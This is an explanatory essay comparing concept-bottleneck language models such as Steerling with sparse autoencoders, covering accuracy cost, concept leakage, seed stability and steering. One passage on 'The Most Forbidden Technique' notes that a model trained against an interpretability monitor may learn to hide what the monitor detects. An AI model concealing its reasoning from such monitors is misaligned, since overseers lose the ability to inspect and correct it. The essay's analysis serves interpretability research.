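The six models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% below them, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues state. They add that every peer used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling. One can check this with the common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The token counts below are those published by the models' developers, and the model sizes are nominal.

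| Model | Training tokens | Estimated FLOPs | Relative to Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1.35 trillion | 6.5 × 10²² | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.6 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 11 |

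The ratios range from 1.3 to 11, and three of the six models fall below 2. Using the paper's slightly higher figure for Steerling would lower the ratios further. Madsen and colleagues themselves write that Steerling is ahead of models "trained at comparable budgets". That description fits Llama 2 and DeepSeek but contradicts the claim that every peer used at least twice as much.

Steerling's lead over those two models depends on a single test, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where it scores 44.4, compared with 13.1 and 17.4. Without GSM8K, its average is 52.9, below Llama 2's 54.0 and DeepSeek's 54.6. Before mid-training, Steerling scored 14.0 on GSM8K. The mid-training data included 16 billion tokens of mathematics, so the lead probably reflects a better choice of data and has little to do with the concept module.

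Some of Steerling's weaknesses also have other causes. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked halfway through pretraining and had fallen to 29.8 by the end. Madsen and colleagues attribute the drop to a schedule that masked more and more of the text. To test this, they continued training from the same checkpoint for 10 billion tokens with each of two schedules. Heavy masking gave a score of 28.0, and uniform masking gave 41.6. The full mid-training run raised the score to 46.4. A better schedule from the start might have given a higher final score with the same concept module.

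LLaDA is the peer most like Steerling, since it is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It scores ten points higher on average, with 1.7 times the computation. The gap varies widely by benchmark. LLaDA is 26 points ahead on GSM8K but 6 points behind on ARC-Challenge, which again suggests differences in the training data. The test formats may also differ, because the peers' scores come from their developers' reports. OLMo 2's score of 79.8 on ARC-Challenge, 27 points above the next best model, is hard to explain without a difference in format.

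After instruction tuning, Steerling averages 33.6 on a different set of six tests, while five of the same peers average 45.4. Steerling's score is about 26% lower, a much wider gap. The gap could come from the concept module, the tuning recipe or the harder tests.

Steerling's results show that a model with a concept module can match ordinary models from 2023 in several areas. But nobody can calculate from them how much better Steerling would have been without the module, because the table includes no 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs trained on the same data without one.

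### What it costs to remove the residual

Madsen and colleagues also ran seven smaller experiments on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, each changing one setting. Most of the changes hardly affected performance. For example, performance didn't improve when the number of unnamed concepts rose from three times the number of named ones to five times, and compressing the vectors for unnamed concepts didn't reduce it.

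Removing the residual, which forces every prediction through the concepts, was the exception. Validation loss was higher from the first tokens and stayed higher throughout training. The HellaSwag score fell from 36% to 31%. Guessing scores 25% on this four-option test, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, partly because they did not know how the drop in performance would compound at larger scales. Ismail and colleagues likewise expected "unacceptable performance losses" if they removed the unknown part of their protein model.

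This changes how to interpret the small performance drops reported elsewhere. With the residual in place, the output head still receives an ordinary hidden state, so the module can reduce performance only indirectly, through the extra training losses, the interventions during training and the computation it uses. The scaling study mainly measures how much performance drops when a model is encouraged to use concepts. The residual experiment is the only one here that measures the drop when a model is required to use them, and that drop was large even with more than 100,000 unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones missed. For classification, a strict bottleneck reduces performance only slightly because the task needs few distinctions.

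Training Steerling to respond to steering, by contrast, seems to have little effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues repeated a mid-training run of 10 billion tokens with short phases of steering training added. Two of five benchmark scores rose and three fell, none by more than 1.6 points.

### A test that would settle the cost

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest open models have trillions of parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Steerling, which in turn has about 47 times as many as the largest Backpack here. Steerling's six peers date from 2023 to early 2025, and tests like GSM8K and MMLU have long been too easy for today's leading models. Even a reliable estimate of the performance loss at 8 billion parameters would therefore have to be extrapolated a long way to apply to the largest current models.

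The decisive experiment would be to train three models of Steerling's size on the same tokens in the same order, with equal total computation: one without the concept module, one with the current module, and one with the module but without the residual. Comparing the first two would show how much encouraging the model to use concepts lowers performance, and comparing the last two would show how much further forcing it to use them does. A fourth model, trained with the concept labels shuffled between passages, would separate the effect of human concepts from that of the extra machinery. The comparison should cover loss on unseen text as well as benchmarks, before and after instruction tuning.

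To find out whether the performance loss grows with model size, one would repeat this at several smaller sizes, shrinking the concept list in proportion so that the module always takes the same share of the computation. Using more than one mix of training text would also be worthwhile, since the performance loss from Ley and colleagues' prototypes depended on the mix.

Steerling's pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and each model in a full-size matched comparison would need about as many. A comparison of 3-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens would need roughly a tenth of that per model and would still be much larger than any matched comparison so far.

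## Does a concept variable hold only what its name says?

A bottleneck that barely reduces accuracy may have good concepts, or it may let through information that its concepts do not describe. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, known as leakage, in 2021. It arises most easily when concept variables take graded ("soft") values instead of yes or no.

### How a "sports" score can carry gender

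In an invented example, a model reads two match reports, one about women and one about men, both labeled "sports". The next word is "she" in the first report and "he" in the second. Only the model's sports score distinguishes the reports, at 0.7 for the women's and 0.9 for the men's. The output head multiplies this score by 10 and adds the result to the logit of "he" relative to "she", while everything else contributes −8.

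| | Sports score | Contribution to "he" over "she" | Everything else | Total | Probability of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's match | 0.7 | 7 | −8 | −1 | 27% |
| Men's match | 0.9 | 9 | −8 | 1 | 73% |
| Women's match, score set to 1 by hand | 1.0 | 10 | −8 | 2 | 88% |

Both original scores are well above 0.5, so a test of concept accuracy would count both as correct. Training can still produce the gap between them because the gap lowers the total loss. If both reports scored 0.9, the concept loss would average 0.11. The model could then only guess the pronoun, so the prediction loss would be 0.69 and the total 0.80. With the leak, the two losses are 0.23 and 0.31, for a total of 0.54.

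In the last row, turning "sports" up to its maximum in the women's report has the harmful side effect of making "he" the likely next word. The contributions are arithmetically correct in every row.

If most sports reports are about men, even a perfect sports variable carries some information about gender, but this correlation is not leakage. A variable leaks only if it reveals more than the true label does, as it does here by giving different scores to two texts with the same label. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this difference, but a model with thousands of concepts could still encode gender by activating a loosely related one.

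### Predicting a concept is not encoding only that concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains each variable $z_j$ to contain the information needed to predict its concept $c_j$, but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. A variable could even encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

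They state the missing requirement in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The concept loss increases $I(Z_j;C_j)$, the information that the variable has about its concept. A true bottleneck would also need

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0$$

which means that, for someone who already knows the concept, the variable reveals nothing more about the input $X$.

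The standard design makes leakage easy because the next layer receives $z_j$ before a sigmoid turns it into a probability. If $z_j$ is 5 for one match report and 8 for the other, the probabilities are 99.3% and 99.97%. The concept loss is close to zero for both, but the next layer can still use the gap of 3. Steerling's output head takes the activations after the sigmoid, which shrinks gaps between high scores but not those between mid-range ones.

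The proposed remedy is the minimal concept bottleneck model. It adds random noise to each variable and penalises the variable for straying from a value that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this value $g(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With $f_j(x)$ for the variable before the noise, and noise of variance one, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{task}}+\beta\sum_j L_{\text{concept},j}+\gamma\sum_j\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x)-g(c_j)\big)^2$$

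where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the second and third terms. In the example, the scores of 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to 0.85 and 2.20 before the sigmoid. With $\gamma$ at 1, the penalties are 2.3 and 0.3, or 1.3 on average, which is far more than the 0.26 that the leak saved. The noise also drowns out any small gap that remains.

### Tests on images

Almudévar and colleagues tested the remedy on five image datasets. They used some image attributes as concepts, held others back, and measured how much the concept variables revealed about the held-back ones. They trained one small network to predict a held-back attribute from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the concept variables together. The leakage score is the second network's improvement over the first, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the attribute.

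| | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, strictest minimal bottleneck | Accuracy, standard bottleneck | Accuracy, strictest minimal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
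| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On Shapes3D, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The strict model was 30% accurate and the standard bottleneck 100%, so most of the standard bottleneck's accuracy must have come from information that none of its concepts named. Its variables also revealed the orientation of the scene, which is irrelevant to the task.

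Concept accuracy did not reveal this problem. On bird photographs it was 96.3% for the standard bottleneck and 95.8% for the strictest minimal one, and on CIFAR-10 it was 84.8% for both. The leakage score can also miss some leakage. With a weaker penalty, it fell to 2.5% on Shapes3D, but the model still identified every shape, so the variables must have carried information that the score did not cover.

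The remedy works much better on simple scenes than on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it barely reduced leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that varied images remain difficult. They also found that models that store each concept as a vector can leak more than an ordinary network, with 43.2% leakage on MPI3D.

Leakage also affected corrections. Replacing several predicted concepts with their true values sometimes caused the standard bottleneck to make more errors. Minimal bottlenecks with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections. On AwA2, where no model leaked much, all the methods performed about equally well.

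### Applying the remedy to language models

The penalty would be hard to use in a model like Steerling. It pulls a variable towards the same value wherever the label is the same, and Steerling's labels cover whole chunks of text, so the "football" variable would have to be as active on "the" as on "striker" in the same chunk. Steerling relies on teacher forcing instead.

The penalty also can't remove information that is already in the labels, such as the class information that automatic concept correction adds to the targets of the CB-LLM classifiers.

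Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future work add an extra variable for useful information that the concepts don't cover. Steerling and the CB-LLM generators already have such side channels. In the match reports, if an unknown concept supplied the gender, the model would gain nothing by also encoding it in the sports score. A side channel can therefore keep unrelated information out of the named variables, but the model may also come to rely on it for most of the prediction.

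### An exact sum can hide a large side channel

Steerling's split of a logit is exact only because the residual is whatever is left over, and a sparse autoencoder's split is exact only because its error term is too. In the earlier example of a text about the record business, the hidden state was (1.4, 0.8), the features reconstructed (1.4, 0) and the error was (0, 0.8). If the output head's row for "royalties" is (0.5, 1), the features contribute 0.7 to the logit and the error contributes 0.8. These add up to the exact logit, 1.5, but the features account for less than half of it.

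Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the model, so nothing encourages the model to keep the information it uses within the features. Steerling's training does change the model, but Madsen and colleagues block the gradients of the reconstruction loss and the original independence loss so that these losses update only the head for unknown concepts. That head therefore learns much as an autoencoder would, except that the model is changing at the same time. In pretraining, the concept loss, teacher forcing and residual dropout encourage the transformer itself to keep information within the concepts.

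To measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts, they use a score called concept contribution:

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

Here $\hat k$, $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ are the known, unknown and residual parts, and $W_y$ is the output head's row for token $y$. The average was 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning.

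The score also counts unknown concepts, so very different models can have the same score. All three rows below are invented, and the first is the earlier Steerling example.

| | Known concepts | Unknown concepts | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly named | 1.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 88% |
| Mostly unnamed | 0.05 | 1.80 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 88% |
| Known and unknown cancel | 5.00 | −4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 90% |

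The last row has the highest score of the three, even though the residual supplies half of the logit. The score also counts anything the concepts add equally to every token's logit, although such an addition does not change the probabilities.

Madsen and colleagues give no figure for the known concepts alone, so one can't tell which row Steerling resembles. Some of their other results suggest that the unknown concepts matter a lot. In a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, compressing the vectors for unknown concepts lowered the contribution score from about 0.90 to 0.80. In Steerling's pretraining, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and was still rising in the final third, when the known and unknown heads became entangled. A rising score therefore does not mean that the known concepts contribute more.

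A better test would remove each part in turn and measure how much the prediction loss rises, as Ley and colleagues did with their prototypes. To test for leakage, one could try to predict gender from the "sports" activation, using only passages labeled as sports. Steerling's labels for references to demographic groups would make this fairly easy. None of the four interpretability metrics in the Steerling paper measures leakage in this way.

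### What the alignment score measures

Known concept alignment is the metric that comes closest to checking the names. The language model judge rates, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens a concept promotes most strongly fit its name. The tokens need not appear in the name, so "Penguin", "Wiley" and "ISBN" all count as fitting "academic publishers". A rating of 3 means that many tokens are off-topic, and 4 means that most fit. Steerling's average was 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction tuning.

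This tests how an active concept changes the output, but not what activates it. The leaky sports variable could pass easily, because its vector might raise "goal", "league" and "coach" most, and the extra weight it gives "he" over "she" would be too far down the list for the judge to see. The score also lacks a baseline, such as the judge's rating of the same tokens against the name of a neighbouring concept.

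### What people judged in the label study

Madsen and colleagues did include such a baseline when they tested the concept names on people. They sampled 100 concepts from across the list and collected the words most characteristic of each. They scored each word by its lift, which is its frequency in passages labelled with the concept divided by its frequency in all passages. If "goalkeeper" is one word in 1,000 in passages about football and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

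Nine people first saw only the word lists. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists, without knowing who or what had written them. This phase covered 34 of the 100 concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
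|---|---|
| Language model (the name in the concept list) | 3.98 |
| Another person, from the word list alone | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

The raters clearly preferred the real names to those of neighbouring concepts, so a language model's names are more than plausible phrases attached to random groups of words. Their advantage over human names means less, because the model saw 50 to 100 tags for each concept while people saw only the word list.

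The word lists came from the training text and its labels, so the study did not involve Steerling's variables. The study shows that people can often recognise the concepts the model was supposed to learn. Madsen and colleagues use it to support their automated alignment score, because both match a name to a list of words. But they do not report asking people to rate the tokens that Steerling's concept vectors promote.

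### Can training on a signal fake it?

A short LessWrong post about Guide Labs' release of Steerling tentatively raises a more general objection and invites expert opinions. The objection is that training the model's activations to match labelled concepts may be a case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to understand it. Such training could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

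The objection is too strong as stated, because removing a concept's contribution does change the logit, but the change could be tiny. Even a model with a low concept loss could have learned to predict all the concept labels correctly as a side task, while the unknown concepts and the residual determined its words.

The nickname also suggests a second danger, that a model penalised for what a monitor detects may learn to hide it. Steerling's concept loss gives the model little reason to do so, since it rewards the model for correctly labelling the topics of ordinary text and does not punish it for revealing a bad plan. The danger would be greater if developers later followed the Steerling paper's suggestion to use rewards to train which concepts a model uses to make decisions.

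The objection applies best to the evidence that larger models become easier to understand. Madsen and colleagues base this conclusion on their finding that all four interpretability metrics improve as models use more computation. But two of these metrics, the concept loss and the independence loss, are part of the training objective, and the reconstruction loss and residual dropout directly encourage a third, concept contribution. More computation should improve all three, whether or not the model becomes easier to understand.

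The forecasts for Steerling's independence loss also depend heavily on the method. A fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16. A second fit, which used model size and training tokens separately and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. The actual value after mid-training was 1.55, better than the first forecast but worse than the second.

Alignment is the best evidence of the four because no loss in the scaling study trained it directly. It improved mainly with the number of training tokens, and the fit based on computation predicted 3.87 for Steerling, close to the actual 3.77. Steerling's score is somewhat less independent because its mid-training included short phases with a loss that pushed the model, when steered towards a concept, to favour the words with the highest lift for that concept. The judge rewards similar behaviour, but the score had already reached 3.73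 before those phases.

Shani argues that even when concepts are built into a model, it is still unclear what it means for the model to represent one. Researchers still need a way to distinguish a concept the model encodes from a feature that only correlates with the objective used to produce it. Tests not used in training, such as the leakage test on withheld attributes, are a good start.

### What if no existing word fits?

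In the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. If so, labeling a model's variable with a familiar word may suggest a match that doesn't exist, even if the label is as accurate as human language allows. The paper proposes coining new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines.

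One reply is that a built-in design trains the variable to match the word, so this objection is a bigger problem for people who name features after training and have to find a word for whatever the model has learned. But even in a built-in design, information that the words leave out can leak into the named variables or go through a side channel. If training prevents both, the model loses accuracy, as the strict bottleneck did on Shapes3D.

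Labels can also be longer than one word. Each of Steerling's known concepts has a one-sentence description, and a phrase is enough to describe the unknown concept for "you" in six languages. But longer descriptions do not always help. Cammarata's neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" is easy to describe, but few people would have thought to group the three.

Shani concludes that neither human categories nor a model's own are always better, and that the right balance depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to find every mention of a particular disease needs the doctors' category, even if the model's own category has different boundaries. A researcher who wants to know what the model has learned from medical text may need categories that no doctor has named.

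## Are built-in parts more stable than recovered ones?

An accurate name is less useful if the part it describes appears only when training starts from a particular set of random weights. Defenders of built-in structure suspect this is true of many features that sparse autoencoders recover. Researchers test this by training the same autoencoder several times on the same language model, changing only the seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights.

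### How many features recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Autoencoders list their features in no particular order, so they matched features across the two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature a unique partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. They matched the encoder vectors and the dictionary vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

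By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their features. For larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Extra runs helped only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses features that a person could understand.

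Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They measured an average similarity of 0.80 over the best pairing on Pythia 160M, after choosing the training settings that maximized this score. This average counts partial resemblance, so it isn't directly comparable to the share of features that pass a threshold. It also hides a wide range, from 0.96 for the most frequently active features to 0.51 for the rarest.

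Training on more data also makes recovered features more stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the smallest runs came close to the full one on reconstruction and several standard tests, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the same features would appear again.

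### What recurs may be what matters

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 96 seeds, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

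Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting unstable ones. They chose the features at random and deleted four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Many unstable features responded to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features.

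Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose some information varies within a plane, and one run learns three vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can produce any point in the plane using non-negative activations. But each vector is 60° from the nearest vector in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as a match.

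Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that lay in one plane. The independent features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another run's unstable features. The region these features span is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so some overlap would arise by chance. But a simple classifier trained to identify unstable features in one run worked about equally well in others, which suggests that they do occupy a characteristic region.

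This is a good defence of autoencoders as a summary of what a model usually does, but a weaker one for auditing, where a rare feature can matter a lot even if deleting it barely changes the average prediction. And if the model's information varies within a plane, a person who names and edits one vector is relying on the axes that one training run happened to produce.

Design choices also affect stability. In the GPT-2 experiment, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, compared with about 10% for those that keep only the 64 largest activations, but they reconstructed the hidden states less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found the penalty version more stable, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. Another option is to pool features from several runs, keep the ones that recur most and retrain briefly. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with almost no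 loss of reconstruction quality. Training several autoencoders is practical because each can take as little as 12 hours on one GPU, far less than pretraining a language model takes.

### Random baselines

Madsen and colleagues also cite *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that partly random autoencoders do about as well as fully trained ones on some tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed or restricted some of an autoencoder's vectors at random values and trained the rest. One test measures how well a single feature detects a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Another, causal editing, measures how well replacing feature activations changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. These are their results for one design on Gemma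 2 2B, averaged over three seeds.

| | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Dictionary vectors kept near random starting values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Dictionary vectors fixed at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder vectors fixed at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test. The one that matches it on causal editing is the least random. Its dictionary vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but such a vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting value. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost everything, so training could move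 each one a long way towards a real feature. The causal editing score fell to 0.681 when the limit was tightened to 0.95, and to 0.554 when the vectors were fixed, so learned directions do seem to matter for editing.

Across two models and several layers and designs, fully trained autoencoders scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Their experiment on artificial data, which they built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, is harder to rebut. Four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, in each case mostly the common ones.

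Automatic descriptions are an especially easy test to pass. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights and found the features about as interpretable as those of trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this with a random GPT-2 and found that the descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Checking whether features recur across runs is therefore a more demanding test, although a quirk of the training method could also recur in every run.

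The standard tests are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar autoencoder variants from three seeds each. On several tests, including the concept detection test above, a different variant scored highest for each seed. On two other tests, some autoencoders scored lower the longer they trained.

### What a fixed list of names guarantees

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features under four conditions:

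- They have the same objective.
- They have enough data.
- Training finds the best solution.
- All the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

The example of the plane violates the last condition, since two different sets of vectors work equally well.

Whole language models have the same problem, because many models can predict equally well with different internal mechanisms. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Madsen and colleagues argue that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation therefore describes one arbitrary model from a large set. They cite work in which the same input feature had opposite effects in models of nearly equal accuracy.

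Steerling's developers address instability by fixing the concept list before training. Different training runs would still learn different weights, but they would share the same concept names, method of calculating contributions and way of representing a missing word. A trained Steerling model also has only one concept module, so there is no recovery step that could give a different result if repeated. The same is true of the neurons in a trained ordinary model. The seed matters when someone trains the model itself. The autoencoder experiments excluded this source of variation by keeping the language model fixed.

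Fixing the list does not guarantee that a name has the same role in every run. In an invented example, two runs of a Steerling-like model give "goal" the same logit in a passage about football.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| "Sports" | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Residual | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logit of "goal" | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The "sports" activation could be 0.9 in both runs, so the concept loss would be identical. But deleting the concept would lower the score for "goal" by 1.35 in one run and by only 0.35 in the other.

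Training runs could also differ in how they divide an effect between related concepts. Teacher forcing uses only the sum of the labelled concepts' vectors, so if two concepts always appeared together in the labels, each run could split that sum differently. The labels specify when a concept should be active in every run, so I expect activations to be more stable than effects. Steerling's teacher forcing experiment supports this distinction, because two models with the same prediction loss differed greatly in how well their concepts promoted fitting words. However, those models differed in a training setting, not just in their seeds.

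### Backpack senses

A Backpack's senses are numbered, but no list of names fixes what each one represents. Hewitt and colleagues found by inspection that, in their model, sense 10 tends to carry the gender bias of words for stereotypically gendered professions, such as "CEO" and "nurse". The design does not reserve sense 10 for gender, and for "science" the same sense favours "settled". Swapping the numbers of two senses, along with the matrices that compute their weights, would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

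Training with a second seed would therefore probably put gender in a differently numbered sense, or spread it over several senses. But some roles seem to recur across separately trained models. Sun and Hewitt's Chinese Backpack, like the English one, has a sense for likely continuations and another for related meanings. This is encouraging, but the models differ in language and training text, and people labeled the senses after looking for patterns.

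No one appears to have published a repeated-seed test of the parts of a Backpack, a CB-LLM or Steerling. Shani wrote in July 2026 that stability tests had focused on post-hoc methods, and listed extending them to concept bottlenecks as an open challenge. The claim that built-in parts are more stable is therefore inferred from the models' design rather than measured directly.

### A fair comparison

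A fair experiment would train ordinary models and concept models with the same transformer backbone on the same text, using five seeds for each. It would then compare three sets of parts:

- a concept module trained together with the model, as in Steerling
- the same module trained afterwards, with the same labels, on the hidden states of the ordinary models
- sparse autoencoders trained on those hidden states from several seeds, with as many features as the module has concepts and as many active at once.

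Without the module trained afterwards, one couldn't tell whether the labels or the built-in design had made the concepts stable.

Researchers could not directly compare vectors from separately trained models, since each model may rotate its hidden states differently. But the models share a vocabulary, so researchers can compare how much each part raises or lowers every token's logit, after subtracting the average change. They can also compare when the parts are active on the same unseen text. For the named concepts, researchers should match parts both by name and with the Hungarian algorithm, which ignores names. Matching by name alone would miss cases where "football" in one run resembles "rugby" in another more than it resembles the other run's "football".

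To compare causal effects, researchers would delete each part in the same passages and check whether the probabilities changed in the same way in every run. Common and rare parts need separate scores. Among standard tests, Chanin's results favour a version of concept detection that uses 113 datasets and the causal editing score that Korznikov and colleagues used. Random dictionaries and shuffled concept labels would show how high each score can get without meaningful parts.

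The experiment would be feasible at a modest scale. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than half as much as the largest runs in Steerling's scaling study.

If the module trained afterwards were as stable as the built-in one, the labels would explain the stability, and developers could get it without changing how they train their models. If only the built-in concepts kept their effects across seeds, that would give defenders of built-in structure direct evidence, which they don't have now.

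## Can the parts be used to steer what a model writes?

A developer can use a finished model's parts to steer it as long as changing them changes the text in the intended way, even if another training run would have arranged the parts differently. A user can also ask for the same change in the prompt, but most early tests did not compare steering with prompting.

### Turning up the senses that fit a topic

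Hewitt and colleagues steer a Backpack towards a topic without any further training. The user supplies a few topic words, such as "arts" and "culture". Let $b$ be a vector with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other token. Each sense vector then gets a score:

$$\text{score}(C(x)_s)=\frac{b\cdot W\,C(x)_s}{\max_y\,W_y\cdot C(x)_s}$$

The top of the fraction is the amount that the sense adds to the logits of the topic words, and the bottom is the most that it adds to any token's logit. A sense therefore scores highly if the topic words are among its favourites. The program ranks all of the model's sense vectors and multiplies the weights of the high scorers by a factor $\delta$:

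$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{s}\alpha_{sij}\,\delta_{sij}\,C(x_j)_s$$

At the strongest of three settings, $\delta$ starts at 3.3 for the top 20% of senses, 3 for the next 20% and 1 for the rest. A sense in the top 20% that would have added 0.5 to the logit of "guitar" initially adds 1.65 instead.

If $\delta$ stayed this high, the model would keep pushing the topic long after reaching it. The program therefore adds up the positive scores that a sense gives to the words written so far, calls the total $a$, and lowers the factor as $a$ grows:

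$$\delta'=g\,\delta+(1-g),\qquad g=\sigma(6-fa)\cdot\frac{1+j}{100}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $j$ is the word's position in the text, and $f$ is a constant, about 2.3 at the strongest setting. (The paper prints $a$ in place of the last $g$, apparently by mistake.) For a word at position 50, the position term, which favours recent words, cuts a factor of 3.3 to about 2.2. The factor then falls to about 1.6 once $a$ reaches 2.6.

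Hewitt and colleagues compared this with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a much slower method that uses gradients to push a transformer's hidden states towards the topic words as it writes. They generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics at each strength and used a separate classifier to check whether each text was on topic. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts as a group resemble human-written web text, with 1 as the best score.

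| | On topic | Tokens taken from the topic words | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unsteered | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, step size 0.05 | 30.3% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| PPLM, step size 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unsteered | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, weak | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
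| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strong | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

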